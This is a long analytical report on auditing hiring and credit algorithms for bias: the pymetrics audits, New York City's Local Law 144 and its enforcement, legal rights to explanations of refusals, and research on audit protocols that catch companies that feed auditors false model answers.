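Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. The company paid for the audit in full, through a grant to the university, before seeing the results. Four of the paper's eight authors were pymetrics employees. The auditors could publish any problems they found after giving the company 30 days to fix them. They received the source code, the completed workbooks for seven models and the underlying data for one of them.

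The auditors confirmed that the code ran the four-fifths test correctly and that the models did not use race or gender. They then tried to defeat the test by supplying manipulated employee data, as a dishonest employer might. None of their attempts produced a biased model that passed. In some cases the search for a fair model removed the bias, and in others it found no acceptable model and deployment stopped.

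The software offered less protection against the company's own staff. A data scientist could upload a model without testing it, and the live system would not repeat the test. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, so deliberately releasing a biased model would take two people. The auditors found this reasonable and concluded that pymetrics had passed.

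That verdict is compatible with the 2026 findings because Wilson and colleagues checked whether the test on the bias group worked as described, while Bommasani and colleagues examined how the models treated actual applicants and could not see how the company developed the models. Wilson and colleagues did warn that the bias group might not represent a job's applicants. They were somewhat reassured by the company's statement that it rechecked models every year on real applicants and replaced those that failed, but the agreed scope of their work excluded these checks.

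*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, the auditors' full report by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, quotes the company's written instructions for testing. Testers were to limit the data to one position or location, run the tests, and then repeat the procedure for each of the others. The instructions therefore called for separate testing that the company did not use in its published analysis. Annual checks done this way should have flagged many of the 82 positions. Neither study can show whether pymetrics skipped the checks, pooled the data, or found the problems and replaced the models later.

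Wilson and colleagues also assumed that pymetrics, which paid for the audit, had supplied representative code and data, and a live demonstration gave some support for this. Their attacks therefore tested whether a client could deceive pymetrics, but not whether pymetrics could deceive an auditor.

### People rejected everywhere

An impact ratio compares groups, so it cannot show whether the same people are denied a recommendation every time. No single employer can see this either, but Bommasani and colleagues could because each applicant had the same identifier across all employers. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

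Some applicants would be rejected everywhere even if the decisions were unrelated. If decisions were independent and every position had a 42% rejection rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and 0.02% of those who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. These figures are rough because rejection rates differ between positions. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rate, and it was also significantly lower than the observed share of people rejected everywhere.

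Relatively few people are involved, because 84% of applicants applied only once. The 10% who failed at all four positions are about 3,600 people, and the 4% who failed at ten are about 20.

One likely cause is that pymetrics stores an applicant's gameplay and reuses it for 330 days. A poor session can therefore count against someone at every pymetrics client they apply to in that period. Also, 42 models were each used by more than one employer, and someone who applies to two positions screened by the same model gets the same score for both. Few people in the data did this.

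Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess of repeated rejections to employers' shared dependence on one vendor. They support this with an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, most of which would not have shared a screening system. Repeated rejection in that experiment was about as common as chance would predict.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed their invented applicants to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ. Employers deciding independently would also reject the same people if each recognised them as weak candidates. The pymetrics study had no measure of applicants' ability, so it cannot show whether shared judgements were correct. It does show that applying to another employer gave people less of a fresh chance than they might expect.

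In a simulation, applicants were rarely rejected by every model. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models, with usable results for 939 people. At least 52 models recommended each of them. Real applicants would not apply for 495 kinds of job, however. When the researchers limited each person to models that screened similar applicants, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions had been independent.

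### Barcelona's employment agency

A model made the recommendation at pymetrics, whereas staff and software share the work at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with vacancies. An analyst turns an employer's request into filters and keywords, a commercial platform called TalentClue returns matching profiles, and the analyst picks a shortlist for the employer. Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited the whole process in *Applied and Filtered*, using about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

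Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rates at which candidates reached a shortlist were less equal:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
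| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

In shortlisting, women did about as well as men for the worst-paid and part-time jobs and worse for the others. They also did worse in shortlisting overall. Parity appeared only in the overall hiring figure. Galdón-Clavell's claim that aggregate parity hides disparities is therefore only partly right, because it compares overall hiring with shortlisting by type of job. The hiring figure is also less reliable, since the agency does not systematically collect results from employers after it sends them a shortlist.

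Audit results also depend on the period examined. The shortlisting gap fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. With equal numbers of men and women, those figures imply that the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.87. An audit would therefore have reported adverse impact in 2017 but not in 2022, although the agency documented no deliberate change to the system.

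The records contained no one aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may never have registered, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. A selection rate is calculated only from the people in the pool, so it would look no worse if a system kept a whole group out.

Galdón-Clavell could not establish whether these gaps came from the candidates, the software, the analysts or some combination. TalentClue kept its matching method from both the agency and the auditor. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used, which keywords they chose or whom the search left out. The data also lacked candidates' qualifications and experience.

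The significance tests also warrant some caution because they treat each pairing as separate evidence, even though one person can appear in many pairings. Galdón-Clavell works for the audit firm Eticas.ai and recommends continuous monitoring, which could bring such firms business. The recommendation is still sensible because the result changed so much over five years.

### Who chooses the unit

Both sets of records show how much a company could gain by choosing a measure in order to pass, though neither shows anyone doing so. From the same recommendations, pymetrics could accurately report a pooled ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants or an average of 0.84 across positions. Both figures pass, but neither reveals the 82 positions that fail. A vendor could therefore get a clean report without altering a model or falsifying a record, and an auditor who received only the ratio could not detect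 the choice of measure.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, and note that official guidance on New York City's audit law appears to let vendors merge data from several employers. Their recommendation would prevent companies from passing by merging data, which is the easiest method, but a company could also pass by dividing its data too finely. Suppose the finance job, in which 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White applicants were recommended, is split into four jobs at four branches, with 10 of 25 and 15 of 25 recommended at each. The ratio is still 0.67 at every branch. The gap was statistically significant in the single job but is not significant at any branch, so none of the four jobs counts as having adverse impact. Adverse impact in small positions can also go undetected when no data has been divided. Bommasani and colleagues could test for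 adverse impact on Black applicants in only 772 of the 1,746 positions.

A regulator could prevent both manoeuvres by setting the unit before anyone sees the results and requiring the counts for every position, which others could then combine as they saw fit. This would take little extra work, because a vendor that scores applicants already has the counts, but it would not help if the counts were false.

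## Published audits and legal duties to explain

Pymetrics decided for itself what to publish about its models, but New York City requires employers to publish some audit results. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021), which the city began to enforce on 5 July 2023, bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless they meet three conditions. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

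The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. In one worked example in the city's rules, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has an impact ratio of 0.58 for White applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool without breaching it, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

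### Who decides whether the law covers a tool

The employer makes this decision. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, which the city's rules limit to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached by other means.

Suppose three employers rent the same tool for scoring résumés. The first shortlists applicants by score alone, so the law applies. The second gives the score 40% of the weight, and experience and a written test 30% each, so the law still applies. The third gives the score and the test 50% each. Because the score no longer outweighs every other criterion, the third employer needs no audit, even though it gives the score more weight than the second does.

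Outsiders cannot see these weights. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that an applicant could be assessed by the same vendor's tool at two companies and be protected by an audit at only one of them, depending on how each company describes its internal process. The law also provides no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is out of scope.

### Why missing audits do not show evasion

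For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City. Most of the sample came from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it leans towards professional jobs.

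These figures do not give a compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the 391 employers had a duty to publish. If 20 of them used tools that the law covers, 18 reports would mean 90% compliance. If 200 did, it would mean 9%. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
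- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit and is withholding it.
- It sends its notices by email or post.
- It has published the documents somewhere hard to find.

An employer that withholds a finished audit of a covered tool is evading the law, and one that relies on a strained reading of the law's scope to avoid an audit may be too. An employer that uses no tool has done nothing wrong, but its website also has no audit, so a missing audit alone doesn't show evasion.

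Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the study, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. The replies did not settle the matter, because most employers did not answer and one that was evading the law would probably also have said it was exempt.

There is better evidence that employers publish selectively. Only nine of 386 impact ratios in the reports the researchers analysed were below 0.8. One employer had taken down its report before the study began, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. In interviews for a companion study, people in the audit industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

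The employers would have had a motive to withhold low ratios. Publishing one could help a rejected applicant sue, and *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine for not publishing at $547,500 a year, which may be less than a discrimination case would cost. Selective publication is therefore a likely explanation for the high published ratios, but it does not show which of the silent employers had low ones.

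### What the published audits leave out

A larger collection shows how much choice employers still have once they accept that the law applies. *Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, analysed all 116 audits the team could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, contained in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the researchers knew of no public register. Some employers also replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group that had already criticised these audits, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

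In this collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The two studies count different things, so this doesn't contradict the figure of nine out of 386. An audit that reports 20 ratios counts towards the 53% even if only one of them is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women.

The auditor normally has to use historical data, which comes from the tool's actual use. If there is too little for a "statistically significant" audit, the rules allow test data instead. About 16% of the reports used test data, and Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the type of data in another 9%. In some cases the test data were applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so the impact ratio is close to 1 however biased the real tool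 is.

Historical data can mislead too, because the rules let several employers share one audit. An employer can rely on pooled data if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool, and the rules set no minimum for how much it must contribute. A small firm whose own ratio is 0.6 could therefore publish a ratio close to 1 if most of the pooled data came from larger firms with fairer results. Pooling hid 82 failing positions at pymetrics in a similar way.

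Readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit contained. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling data across employers might explain this, but Gerchick and colleagues could not determine the cause.

When a tool gives scores, the auditor must compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but employers set their own cut-offs. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and those are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.33, which the audit does not have to include.

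The most common gap was missing demographic data, which affected some applicants in 83% of the audits. Auditors must report how many people they left out because their sex or race was unknown, but they do not have to estimate how those people might change the results. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far each ratio could move if all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and the tool had selected either all or none of them.

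The city's example shows how wide the range can be. The tool selected 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people are unclassified. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected every one, the Black selection rate would be 170 / (390 + 250), or 27%, and the ratio would fall to 0.51. If the tool selected every one, the ratio would rise to 1.27.

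Under these extreme assumptions, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge are unlikely, 70% of the ratios they could test might be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as known ones, the figure fell to 28%. In the city's example, about 38 of the 250 would then be Black, and the ratio could still be as low as 0.77. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable because employers cannot force applicants to state their race, but an auditor could still report the range and calculate the selection rate of the people who did not answer.

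Some audits did not calculate the impact ratio as the rules require. The ratio compares each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, so it cannot exceed 1, yet 54% of audits contained a ratio above 1. The auditors had evidently compared groups with one that was not the most selected, which can turn a failure into a pass. If three groups have selection rates of 60%, 50% and 42%, the third group's ratio is 0.70 against the first but 0.84 against the second. Gerchick and colleagues attribute these cases mainly to different readings of the rule and do not allege manipulation.

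### Enforcement in New York City

Distinguishing employers that evade the law from those that are exempt would require access to internal documents. That task falls to New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has relied mostly on complaints. On its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, the department invites people to report employers that used a tool without an audit, a published summary or a notice. But applicants who never received a notice will rarely know that an employer used a tool.

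Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. The department had also not received many complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that judged the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the main results. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of which never reached the department.

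*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a fuller account. The 17 potential problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and the public posting of results. Nobody has confirmed them as violations, and one company may account for several. One test caller to the hotline was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. DCI would benefit from stricter enforcement.

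The 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, so both reviews covered only companies that had already published an audit. The reviews show that the department missed faults in documents it had, but they provide no information about employers that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources justified its reliance on complaints. The first claim is weak because a low number of complaints is little evidence of compliance when applicants rarely know they have grounds to complain and most test calls were misrouted.

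It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and more help from the city's technology office. It declined to take the steps that would have tested whether silent employers are really exempt: researching why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations without a complaint, and investigating all of the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

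The sources disagree about whether the department could investigate proactively. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving it no power to do so. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement but that the department rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the obstacle is money and priorities, which a city can change without a new law.

Both began to change in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026),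 Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. These steps make it more likely that someone will check an employer's claim to be exempt, but the employer still decides first whether the law applies.

### Reasons for a refusal

Local Law 144 requires employers to tell candidates about the tool, but not why it rejected them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses, and candidates can ask what type of data it uses. Connecticut and Illinois also don't require reasons. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that earlier versions of a Connecticut bill would have made employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision. Legislators dropped that duty, and the final law requires only notices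 when it takes effect in October 2027. Illinois has required employers to give notice of AI use since January 2026, but the state has postponed the detailed rules.

Lenders have owed applicants more since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, Ruth's lender must give her the actual principal reasons for its decision or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough, and the official commentary on Regulation B says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. This duty is in the statute itself, so it survived the 2026 federal rule that ended disparate-impact liability under the same act.

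The lender still has a choice in how it finds accurate reasons. For scoring systems, the commentary allows it to look for the factors on which Ruth fell furthest below either the average of all applicants or the average of those who only just passed. The first comparison splits her 19-point shortfall in the same way as SHAP. For the second, suppose that those who just passed earn £34,000, owe £2,000 and have four years in the job, which gives them exactly 60 points.

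| | Points Ruth lost against all applicants | Points Ruth lost against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 4 |
| Debt | 3 | 7 |
| Years in the job | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 15 |

Debt is the least important of the three factors by the first method and the most important by the second. If the letter gave only one reason, Ruth would learn either that her income was too low or that her debt was too high, depending on the method. Both statements would be true of the same points table, and she would not know that the lender could choose the method.

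### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what that phrase means on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells credit information.

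The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling Ruth that an income of £45,000 would have been sufficient.

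The company had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An official can therefore compare the explanation with the real procedure even if the person cannot, which matters when the deployer is the adversary.

The ruling applies now, but the right covers only decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender whose staff genuinely review each score may fall outside it, so the scope again depends partly on how the company organises its work. The Court had already limited this exclusion in 2023, when it ruled in a case on the German credit agency SCHUFA that the score itself counts as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

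The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, even when a human makes the final decision. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so it is debatable whether the right already applies. Until those duties take effect, a refused applicant in the EU has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

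### Whether the explanations are accurate

There is little public evidence on this point, mainly because nobody has to produce it. A US lender sends its reasons privately to each applicant, and Regulation B does not require an independent auditor to compare them with the model. The GDPR does not require a routine comparison either. The finance professional's insistence on manual checks of machine-written explanations suggests that some firms see the risk, but it does not show how often their letters are wrong.

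CK's case is a rare example of a court comparing an explanation with a result. The Vienna court that referred the case to Luxembourg observed that the two did not match. The information Dun & Bradstreet had supplied suggested CK was a very good credit risk, but the assessment had led the operator to refuse a contract for €10 a month. This case does not show how common such contradictions are or prove that the company intended to mislead.

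The contradiction was also unusually easy to see. If the explanation had named a plausible weakness that played no part in the score, CK would have had no reason to doubt it. Ruth would have no reason to doubt such an explanation in her letter either. She could catch a false reason if she had the points table, but if the model used thousands of variables, she would need a regulator or a court to examine the model for her. CK got that scrutiny only through litigation that ended years after the refusal.

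## Proofs and tests on audits that question a model from outside

A regulator that doubts a refusal letter can test the lender's model directly. In a black-box audit, the auditor sends applications to the model and compares the approval rates of two groups, without seeing the model itself or its training data. The lender no longer selects the records, but it still produces every answer, so it can use its real model for customers and give the auditor different answers.

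One company has reportedly adapted to a regulator's questions in a similar way. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. According to Reuters, Meta then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, which cost less than checking advertisers systematically. The case concerns fraud, but a lender that can see the questions in a fairness audit could do the same.

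The other evidence on altered answers comes from proofs and from simulations, most of which use public datasets. It shows how easily a deployer could cheat, but not how often deployers cheat.

### How few altered answers hide a gap

Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each group, and tolerates a gap of up to 0.10 between the approval rates. The lender's model would approve 100 applicants in group A (50%) and 78 in group B (39%). The gap is 0.11, so the lender fails. If the lender changes two refusals in group B to approvals, that group's rate rises to 40%, the gap falls to 0.10, and the lender passes.

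Godinot and colleagues prove that it could not pass with fewer changes. One changed answer affects the rate of only one group, and moves it by 1 divided by the size of that group. The largest possible step is therefore 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group. If d is the true gap and ε is the tolerance, the number of changed answers m must satisfy

m ≥ (d − ε) × n_min

rounded up to a whole number. Here that gives (0.11 − 0.10) × 200 = 2.

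Small groups make cheating easier. If the audit covers 380 people from one group and 20 from the other, changing a single answer in the smaller group moves its rate by 0.05. In a larger audit, the lender must change more answers, but the same share of the total. With 4,000 questions split equally between the groups, it must change 20 answers instead of the two needed with 400, which is one in 200 in both cases.

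### Checking answers the auditor already holds

An auditor can include some questions whose true answers it already knows. Godinot and colleagues call these questions canaries. For example, a regulator could collect decision letters from 50 real applicants and submit their applications again during the audit. If the lender's answer differs from the letter, the lender needs to explain why.

The probability of catching at least one altered answer is

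1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

where n is the number of questions in the audit, m is the number of altered answers and k is the number of questions with known answers. Godinot and colleagues define q as the probability that the deployer cannot tell a known-answer question from the others. They assume that a deployer never alters an answer to a question it recognises. When q is 1, each known answer has a chance of m/n of being one the lender altered. The table applies the formula to the audit of 400 applications with q = 1.

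| Known answers | Chance of detection, 2 answers altered (hides 0.01) | Chance of detection, 20 answers altered (hides 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% |
| 50 | 22% | 92% |
| 200 | 63% | Over 99% |

The check works well against a lender whose gap is far over the limit, but poorly against one whose gap is only slightly over. The formula treats each known answer as an independent draw, so it understates detection when known answers make up much of the audit. With 200 different known answers among the 400, the chance of catching a lender that changed two answers would be 75%. But an auditor who already held 200 genuine decisions could estimate the gap from those alone.

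The value of q may also be low. A lender could look up every audit question in its customer records and answer truthfully whenever it found a match. Regulators could then collect any number of letters without catching the lender. Even at q = 0.5, regulators with 50 known answers would catch two changes only 12% of the time.

The known answer must also be the one the deployed model gives, even if it is wrong. Godinot and colleagues suggest getting these answers from crowd workers or from the company's public interface. Crowd workers' answers are a weaker check because the deployed model makes mistakes, so a mismatch would not prove that the company lied. The public interface avoids this problem if the company has not updated its model in the meantime.

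### Using prior knowledge of the model or the task

Knowing what type of model the lender uses can save an auditor many questions. *Active Fairness Auditing*, a 2022 paper by Yan and Zhang, assumes that the auditor knows which family of models the deployer's model belongs to. According to Ajarra and Basu's 2026 paper, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, the auditor in this method asks questions on which the remaining candidate models disagree and discards the candidates that do not fit the answers, until all those left have the same gap between groups.

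Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone whose score reaches some cut-off, and that there are 100 possible cut-offs. Each question about an applicant in the middle of the remaining range eliminates about half of the possibilities, so seven questions are enough to find the cut-off. The auditor can then calculate each group's approval rate. But a lender whose real cut-off is 60 could answer as if it were 45, where the gap between the groups' approval rates happens to be small. All seven answers would be consistent with each other, and the auditor would have reconstructed a model that the lender doesn't use on customers.

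*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that this weakness is general. If the deployer knows which models the auditor would consider plausible, and at least one of them is fair, the deployer can give the answers that model would give and appear both fair and honest. An auditor who relies on a public dataset or a published benchmark model therefore has no protection against a deployer that knows about it.

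Alternatively, the auditor can use a private dataset with known outcomes, such as whether past borrowers repaid. The auditor counts how often the deployer's answers differ from these outcomes and treats too many mismatches as evidence of manipulation. Honest models also make mistakes, so the auditor must allow some mismatches. A dishonest deployer can therefore manipulate some answers undetected, as long as the mismatches this adds to its real model's mistakes keep the total within the limit.

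For example, suppose the auditor allows 80 mismatches in 400 answers and the lender's real model makes 60. The lender can add 20 more without exceeding the limit, which is enough to move one group's approval rate by 10 percentage points if each group has 200 people. The lender can hide more changes if some of them correct the model's mistakes.

The chance of detection depends on how much outcomes differ between the groups in the auditor's dataset. If there is no gap, the deployer can always move its answers to parity without moving further from the outcomes, so the chance is zero. The chance rises with the gap, and detection becomes certain once no set of answers with equal approval rates would fall within the auditor's limit. The formula behind these results assumes that an honest model never exceeds the limit and that all models within it are equally likely. The second assumption is made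 for convenience, since an auditor rarely knows how likely each model is.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on models that predicted employment from US census data for Minnesota and models that predicted attributes such as smiling from photographs of celebrities. To simulate cheating, they took four standard methods for making models fairer and applied them only to the answers given to the auditor. The simulated platforms could change the measured gap by 10 to 20 percentage points, which in most cases was enough to hide it completely.

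The researchers then set a detection limit based on the most accurate model they could train and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions. For smiling, which models predict accurately, the gap a platform could hide shrank to zero. In the other three cases they show, a platform could still hide part of a gap. Loan repayment is hard to predict, so Ruth's lender could probably hide part of a gap too.

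### Hiding which questions belong to the audit

In the original example, the lender needs only two changes because it knows which 400 answers the auditor will use. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that hides the auditor's selection from the lender. The auditor and the lender first agree on a longer list, for example 2,000 applications. The lender's model answers all of them, and the lender sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the answers so that it can't change them later. The auditor then picks 400 applications at random and fetches those answers by private information retrieval, a technique for reading entries in a database without its owner learning which ones.

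The auditor sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, and the lender does not have to modify its model. Retrieval was also fast, taking about a millisecond with a 128-kilobyte database and less than four seconds with an eight-gigabyte one.

But a longer list does not by itself make a lie easier to catch. If each group has 1,000 applications on the list, the lender must change 10 answers to bring the gap down from 0.11 to 0.10. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so each known answer is just as likely to miss the changed ones.

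Any improvement comes from the lender's uncertainty about the sample. If the gap across the whole list is exactly 0.10, the auditor will find a larger one in its random sample of 400 about half the time, and the lender will fail. To pass reliably, the lender must reduce the gap further. Removing the whole gap of 0.11 would mean altering 110 answers, and an auditor with 50 known answers would catch the lender 94% of the time, compared with 22% in the ordinary audit. A lender that accepts even odds of passing needs only the 10 changes, and its chance of being caught through a known answer remains 22%.

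The paper's main theorem therefore supports a weaker claim than its abstract, which states that a cheating provider must falsify many more answers. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with a chosen probability:

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min

Here d is the gap across the whole list, N_min is the size of the smaller group on the list, n_min is its size in the sample, and δ is the risk of failure that the lender accepts. The square root is a safety margin against an unlucky sample. The theorem does not prove that fewer changes would fail.

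Godinot and colleagues calculated detection rates for seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, setting the tolerance at half of each model's gap. Three of them show the range, with 50 known answers in each case:

| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary audit | Hidden audit |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (US criminal defendants), race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit-card customers, gender | 20% | 36% |
| Social media posts, language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

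Detection roughly doubles in the last two rows because the researchers assumed that the provider would remove the whole gap in the hidden audit but only half of it in the ordinary one. They assumed this because the safety margin was larger than the tolerance in all seven cases. The rates for social media posts are low because the gap was small and the smaller group made up only 8% of the list.

The lender also knows the entire list, so it can prepare acceptable answers for all 2,000 applications and keep using its real model for customers. The auditor therefore still needs known answers, and the list must resemble the lender's actual applicants.

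### Outvoting false answers

An auditor can also try to get the right result even if some answers are false. In Ajarra and Basu's method, the auditor submits one applicant from each group and receives only the difference between the two decisions. The answer is 1 if the model approves only the first applicant, −1 if it approves only the second and 0 if it treats them alike. The average of these answers equals the gap between the approval rates. Ajarra and Basu call the functions they learn from these comparisons "bias probes". The idea was inspired by probes trained on a network's activations, but bias probes use only the model's answers.

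The format is also meant to make the model harder to copy. This protection is only partial because an answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions.

To withstand manipulation, the auditor replaces each comparison with many similar ones and takes the most common answer. Such an answer can mislead because the deployer altered it, with probability at most p, or because the similar applicants genuinely received different decisions, with probability at most ρ. The combined error rate is β = p + ρ − pρ, and it must be below one half for the vote to work. The number of repetitions for each comparison is

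2 ln(2N/δ) / (1 − 2β)²

where N is the number of comparisons the audit would otherwise need and δ is the accepted risk of failure. For 1,000 comparisons, a 5% risk and similar applicants who always receive the same decisions, the auditor needs 34 repetitions if the deployer alters 10% of answers. At 40%, it needs 530, or more than half a million comparisons in total.

The guarantee assumes that the deployer alters any answer with a probability of at most p, whatever the question. The lender who needs only two changes violates this assumption because it picks two refusals in group B and changes them every time, so the probability for those questions is 1. A lender that runs a separate model for auditors would violate it too, and asking about similar applicants could produce the same false answer again.

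The tests used the kind of manipulation that the theory allows. On COMPAS data with a linear model, an attack probability of 0.40 increased the error in the estimated gap only from 0.019 to 0.021, and the deployer did not hide the gap in any of five runs. The error rose from 0 to 0.074 for an auditor that tried to reconstruct the model, and from 0.03 to 0.05 for Yan and Zhang's method. However, the attack probability for Yan and Zhang's method could be at most 0.12, so the methods did not face equally strong attacks.

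### Auditors who work for the company

Several organisations may have to share an audit because none has enough suitable questions alone. Hospitals or employers, for example, cannot share patient records or job applications, but each can question the model and report how many people from each group received a positive decision. Adding these counts gives the overall gap between groups. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method is weak because nobody can check a participant's counts.

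In one simulation, a language model labelled comments as toxic, and the true gap between comments about Christians and Muslims was 0.23. Adding two dishonest auditors to twenty honest ones was enough to bring the estimated gap within the tolerance of 0.05. Taking the median of the auditors' reports is a common defence, but it also discards reports from honest auditors whose data are unusual.

The researchers' system, Auditopus, limits each auditor to a fixed number of questions per round and compares each report with the same auditor's earlier ones. An honest auditor who samples from one collection should report similar rates each time, apart from chance variation. The system measures how many standard deviations a report is from that auditor's history, caps this score S at 8 and multiplies the report by 1/(1 + S)². A report one standard deviation away counts for a quarter, and one eight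 or more away counts for 1/81.

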